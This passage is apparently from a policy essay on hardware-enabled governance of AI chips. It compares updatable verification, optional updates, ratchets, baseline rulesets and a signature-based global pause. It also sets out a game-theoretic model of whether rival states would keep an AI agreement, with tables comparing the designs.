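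Engineers could reduce that danger by designing and testing a mechanism in the open but leaving it out of the chips on sale. A government that later wanted the mechanism would start with a design that outsiders had already attacked and repaired, with its safeguards written down. This would shorten the delay, because a finished prototype might save much of the time needed to add the hardware to new chip designs. The new chips would still take roughly three to four years to replace the old ones, which is most of a presidential term.

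## Which kinds of change could be allowed safely

A government that adopted an existing, tested design would still have to decide which parts of it could be changed later. Designers could allow some kinds of change and block others, though people arguing about chip rules often assume the only options are an authority that can rewrite everything or a chip that nobody can alter. At least five designs allow only some kinds of change, and they differ a great deal in what someone who captured the power to change the rules could do with it.

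### Verification that cannot disable a chip

A designer could make the chip's measurements updatable but leave out any way to stop the chip. Measurements need updates because they are easy to get wrong. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back with a note that it has taken 3,000 operations so far. If each chip keeps only a running total, the first chip then records 5,000, because it counts its own 2,000 twice. Keeping a separate count for each contributing chip prevents this error.

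Owners would willingly install that correction, because the old version overstated their work. If a bug understated their work, some would prefer to keep the bug. But each report identifies the version of the rules that produced it, so inspectors could refuse reports from the faulty version, and nobody would have to force the update.

Aarne and Petrie argue that verification would hardly increase a government's ability to abuse its power, because it can't restrict anything directly. The owner would always know what the chip was about to prove, and could refuse a demand he thought illegal. A captured government could still prosecute him for refusing. Petrie and colleagues explain that to show no training run exceeded a limit, the owner has to account for the data centre's whole capacity, including idle chips. A hostile official could treat any gap in those accounts as grounds for a raid.

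All this assumes that the hardware has no hidden ability to stop the chip. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is on the path between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can block data as well as read it. "Verification only" would then be a firmware setting that a later update could change. To rule this out, designers would have to give the processor a copy of the traffic instead of control over it, and choose a casing that reveals tampering without disabling the chip. Letting owners decline updates would be a weaker protection, since a government can order them to accept.

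### Updates that owners can decline

Optional updates can also add rules that the chip enforces. For example, an authority might offer a lower cap on the size of training runs. Owners who never planned a large run might install it to reassure their customers or their government, but the owners that regulators worry about most would decline.

Petrie and colleagues suggest making voluntary rules more dependable through what they call binding commitments. An owner puts his chips under a ruleset for a fixed period, can't undo the choice until the period ends, and can prove to others that he has made it. Two rival states could use such commitments without creating an authority over both of them. Since neither would want to go first, they could take turns committing a fraction of their chips. If the fraction were 10%, a state whose rival backed out would have tied up only 10% more of its chips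 than the rival had. Each side could also promise to renew its commitment well before it expires, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

A captured government could order companies to make commitments they didn't want. But the commitments would stop restricting the chips when their period ended, unless the government forced the companies to renew them.

### A ratchet towards permission

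A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie discuss a version in which new rules can permit more than the old ones but never less. They point out that optional updates already come close to this, because owners will mostly install updates that give them more freedom.

The two designs lead to different outcomes when somebody threatens the owner. If a government orders a company to install an optional update that restricts its chips, the company may give in. A chip with a built-in ratchet would reject the update even if the company tried to install it.

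To allow only changes that loosen the rules, the chip has to compare the new rules with the old ones. This is easy if the rule is a numerical cap, because the chip can reject any lower number, or a list of permitted jobs that can only grow. But flexHEG's rules are meant to be programs, and no procedure can determine in every case whether one program permits everything that another does. A built-in ratchet therefore suits simple rules much better than complicated ones.

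Aarne and Petrie admit that a ratchet is often the wrong choice. If researchers discover a new danger, the authority can't add a restriction in response. It can't make owners fix a security flaw that benefits them. It also can't introduce new types of control later, such as licences for individual devices, although anyone worried about capture would see this last limit as an advantage.

They can imagine a ratchet working after a serious AI incident, if it convinced governments that the danger was real but left them unsure how great it was. New chips would start with a ban on all jobs above a moderate number of operations, and updates would add exceptions as researchers showed that particular kinds of work were safe. This would be less drastic than it sounds, because nearly all existing chips would lack the ban. The restricted chips would go first to data centres that only run approved models,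 and research would move to them gradually after a pause. But better methods would eventually make jobs below the threshold dangerous too, and the authority could not lower the threshold.

A ratchet also lets whoever captures the power to change the rules favour their friends. They couldn't take away permissions that owners already had, but they could write the next exception to fit a friend's model and refuse exceptions to everyone else.

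### A minimum that no update can remove

A baseline ruleset lets the authority tighten the rules, but only up to a limit. If the current rules expire, the chip falls back to a permanent minimum instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights.

According to Petrie and colleagues, the minimum could protect any computation on a small enough group of chips with slow links to the outside, much like a fixed set. It could also protect a list of jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a known model with its safeguards in place. Later authorities couldn't withdraw those signatures.

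Suppose the baseline protects groups of up to 128 chips, and someone who has captured the power to change the rules targets a company with 10,000 chips. At worst, they could split its data centre into 79 separate groups. The company could still serve any model that fits in one group, but it couldn't train a large one. That might put an AI developer out of business, though it might barely affect a newspaper.

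Aarne and Petrie think that a baseline that allows most ordinary uses might remove the need for a separate way to extend old rules, because an approver's refusal to sign would do much less damage. Major states would probably still refuse any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

However, a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of flexHEG. The chip would have to determine how many other chips it was connected to and how fast its outside links were, even if its owner was trying to fool it. An owner who found a loophole in the baseline could refuse the update that fixed it, and could let the current rules expire in order to exploit it.

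Somebody also has to set the minimum. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous minimum would leave the authority with little to govern, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having none. Permanently approving particular models is also risky, because people may not discover how a model can be misused until long after its release.

### Rules about future rules

A more ambitious safeguard would prohibit certain kinds of update. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on future rules that favour or disadvantage particular states. It is hard to see how a chip could apply this ban, because a new limit on one type of model looks neutral even if only one country uses that type.

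According to Petrie and colleagues, the chip would need all its rules written in one formal language, which would also contain exact definitions of terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch". A permanent bottom layer of firmware would check each new ruleset against those definitions, and its developers would have to get this layer right the first time. The language would have to be rich enough to express rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for engineers to be sure what it can't express.

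Limits on how far a number can change are far easier to state. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a setting within a specified range could take fewer signatures than rewriting the whole system. A designer could go further by making the range permanent and letting updates change only that setting. For example, a chip's cap on training runs might be adjustable between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The chip would only have to check one number. If training methods became 3 times as efficient each year, lowering the cap from the top of that range to the bottom would offset about four years of those gains.

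### Permission for every chip or none

Fear of capture is mostly fear of selective use, in which a ruler stops his opponents' chips and keeps his own running. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sketched a design that would prevent this. He would rather begin with legal liability for harm caused by AI. But if he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

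His scheme covers industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. Each industrial machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so anyone who had this week's set could run any machine in the world.

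Operating licences, by contrast, are made for individual chips, so whoever issues them can approve one owner and refuse another. Petrie suggests that later versions of his security blocks could permit only specific models or approved jobs. Someone who captured the power to give these approvals could then allow the government's propaganda system and block everything the opposition runs.

Under Buterin's signature scheme, a captor who wanted to stop one data centre would have to keep out a small, widely copied file that somebody could carry in on a memory stick. The captor might instead persuade the three bodies to send their signatures privately to his friends. To prevent this, Buterin offers an option in which machines also require proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers hold copies of. The captor's friends could then run their machines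 only in weeks when everybody else could run theirs.

Because all three bodies must sign, anyone who captures one of them can still stop every covered machine on Earth within about a week. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier for three governments, there is a 49% chance that somebody captures at least one body. Requiring only two signatures would cut the chance of a captor being able to stop everything to about 10%, but an honest body that saw danger could then no longer order a pause alone.

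Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until a crisis came. That holds as long as all three bodies keep signing, but any of them could demand something in return for its next signature. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* objects to complete shutdowns partly because they disrupt unrelated work on the same system, and Buterin's pause would cause such disruption across most of the world's AI at once. The disruption might deter a captor whose own country depends on AI, but not one who had kept a stock of machines without the trusted chip. Buterin also argues that putting the requirement in hardware would make it hard to exempt particular users, and that random inspections could verify the scheme.

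The machines would also need a reliable clock. If each set of signatures allowed a week of running time whenever the owner chose to use it, an owner who left his machines off for ten weeks could save ten sets and run the machines for the first ten weeks of a pause. Petrie and Aarne note a similar risk with chips that measure time by counting their own cycles.

Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. His design therefore suits someone who wants an emergency brake for a few years, but it would be of little use for administering a detailed treaty.

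### Would states keep to an agreement?

Whether chips need enforceable rules at all depends partly on how tempting it would be to break an agreement without them. Aarne and Petrie study this with a simple model of two rival states, or blocs, that have already made an agreement. Each can keep to it or secretly break it. Once one side discovers that the other has cheated, both abandon the agreement and race to develop AI. The model uses four quantities:

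- U(C) is the value to a state of the agreement holding. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race. If U(W) is 1.5, a state values winning half as much again as a lasting agreement.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe.

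Catastrophe and defeat both count as 0. A state that cheats can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement holds while that is worth less than keeping to it:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35. The agreement then holds as long as P(W|D), a state's chance of winning if it cheats, is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. That chance would be 0.5 if neither side had a head start, so cheating would have to raise a state's odds of winning from even to about three to one before the agreement failed.

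The figure for P(doom) comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10%, because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than average and because the survey left out smaller catastrophes. U(W) is closer to a guess. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, they calculate, it would be somewhere between 2 and 10. The result depends heavily on that choice:

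| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of catastrophe, P(doom) | The agreement holds if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

In the last row a state would cheat even without a head start.

If a race is dangerous enough, even a state that is certain to win does better by not cheating. Aarne and Petrie give the condition for this as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but their inequality implies P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% instead of 67%, so agreements are safer than the printed formula implies. When U(W) is 4, the correct threshold is 75% instead of 25%, so some agreements that are safe under the printed formula are actually very unstable.

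The same inequality determines whether a state would join in the first place. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning and a U(W) of 1.5 would sign only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. A state that was behind could offer the leading state concessions to make signing more attractive.

### Why the flexHEG authors lean towards verification

In the model, Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification rests on P(W|D), the first cheat's chance of winning. That chance is lower if the victim can drop its own restraint at once than if its chips keep obeying enforced rules that the cheat has secretly learned to escape. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable and less open to abuse than enforced rules, provided that it would deal with the dangers as long as nobody defeated it.

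They make an exception for violations so fast and decisive that a state could gain an unbeatable lead, or cause a disaster, before anyone responded. Catching such a violation afterwards would be useless. If chips reported almost in real time, the violation would have to be over within perhaps hours, and in April 2025 they didn't find this particularly plausible. The exception would cover more cases if reports came less often. A state that had to report every three months might have most of that time to act before anyone could detect a violation.

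Another weakness of verification is that all the chips remain able to do forbidden work, so if the agreement broke down, both sides could immediately use all their capacity for it. In the model, this danger counts in favour of verification because a higher P(doom) makes states more reluctant to cheat. That is a reasonable account of deterrence, but it means that failures of the agreement would be more disastrous, though less frequent.

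The model leaves out a lot. It values both defeat by a rival and destruction by AI at 0, although Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.5, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. Real states can also cheat a little, for instance by refusing one inspection, and a state almost sure to win could give up some of its lead to make its AI safer.

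More seriously, the model assumes that both sides can cheat. Under verification, any state can cheat at any time, but under enforcement it must first find a way to unlock its chips. The inequality only describes how tempted a state is to cheat if it can already unlock them. If unlocking them proved nearly impossible, enforced agreements might almost never break.

It also treats a state as one person whose values never change. A ruler who captured a government might value winning at 4 where his predecessor valued it at 1.5. According to the table's last row, he would then break an agreement that his predecessor had good reason to keep. With only verification in place, he could leave the agreement overnight, but an enforced ruleset would still bind him unless he could unlock his chips. The risk of capture is therefore a reason not to give a government power over other people's chips, but also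 a reason to have something that restrains a captured government.

### Three cases

The table compares what the designs would do in three situations. In the first, a treaty lowers the cap on training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^25. In the second, a faction controls every signature that its country's chips require and wants to stop a rival's data centre. In the third, engineers find a flaw that lets owners exceed the cap. Ansari describes enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical, so most of the table compares plans.

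| Design | A treaty lowers the cap | A captured executive targets a rival's data centre | A flaw lets owners exceed the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed rule | The old cap lasts as long as the chips | He gains no power over existing chips | It lasts as long as the chips |
| Updatable verification | Chips can prove compliance, and governments must punish breaches | He can demand reports but can't stop the chips | Inspectors reject reports from unpatched chips |
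| Optional updates | The new cap binds owners who install it | The owner can decline, unless threats persuade him | Cheats keep the flaw |
| Ratchet towards permission | Chips reject the lower cap | Chips reject the new restriction | Chips may reject the patch |
| Baseline under forced updates | The new cap applies, down to the baseline | He can reduce the data centre to the baseline | A patch reaches everything except the baseline |
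| Permission for all or none | The bodies can only stop everything | He can stop everyone or no one | Machines that escape keep running through a pause |
| Full updatability | The new cap applies once the old rules expire | He can single out the rival's chips | Every owner must patch or lose the use of the chips |

Only forced updates can impose the treaty's new cap on unwilling owners, and they work only on chips that contain the mechanism. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that favours governing AI through hardware, acknowledges that a significant fraction of the world's computing power would remain outside any such scheme during a long transition. It argues that controlling the new chips entering the market would be enough, because the ungoverned share would shrink. That argument is weaker if older chips become more dangerous as methods improve. Verification would also miss chips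 without the mechanism, but governments could partly make up for this by inspecting older data centres.

The second case depends on whether a rule can single out particular chips. Every flexHEG chip has its own identity, so a rule that all chips run could contain a list of the chips that must stop. Petrie and colleagues observe that a ruleset's makers couldn't easily target one owner because the ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, but such a list would let them do it. A designer could make this harder by keeping the chip's identity and location away from the part that runs the rules. A captor would then have to describe his target indirectly, for example by the kind of model it uses, and would probably stop other owners' chips too.

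The second case also assumes that the captor holds every signature he needs. If other governments had to approve each rule, he couldn't single out anybody's chips, even if they had no baseline.

The table also doesn't distinguish flaws that help owners from flaws that hurt them. If a bug let strangers lock other people's chips, owners would quickly install the fix under any design that allowed one. The case for forcing patches therefore depends on flaws that owners want to keep. Such flaws are manageable in a verification scheme, because inspectors can stop accepting the unpatched version, but an enforcement scheme with such a flaw restrains only owners who choose not to exploit it.

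A ratchet makes the problem worse. Closing a loophole takes away something the old rules allowed in practice, so a strict ratchet might reject the repair even when the owner wants it. Designers could exempt security patches, but anyone who captured the power to change the rules could then describe their next restriction as a patch.

If inspectors and other governments could respond to violations in time, updatable verification would have the best results of the seven. The authority can update it as the treaty changes, it gives anyone who captures the update power no way to turn chips off, and it can handle most flaws. Someone who expects violations to happen too fast for a response needs chips that can block a training run. Combining a permanent range with a baseline may be the most promising way to limit that power. For example, the authority could move the training cap between 10^25 and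 10^27 operations and change nothing else. If its signatures stopped coming, the cap would fall to 10^25 and the chip would keep working.

A captor could then hold back everybody's largest training runs, but couldn't stop a newspaper from using AI or write a rule that applied only to its chips. The treaty's lower cap would take effect, because it lies within the range. But the permanent code would have to count operations correctly and tell training from use, and if the designers got either wrong, nobody could make owners accept the repair.
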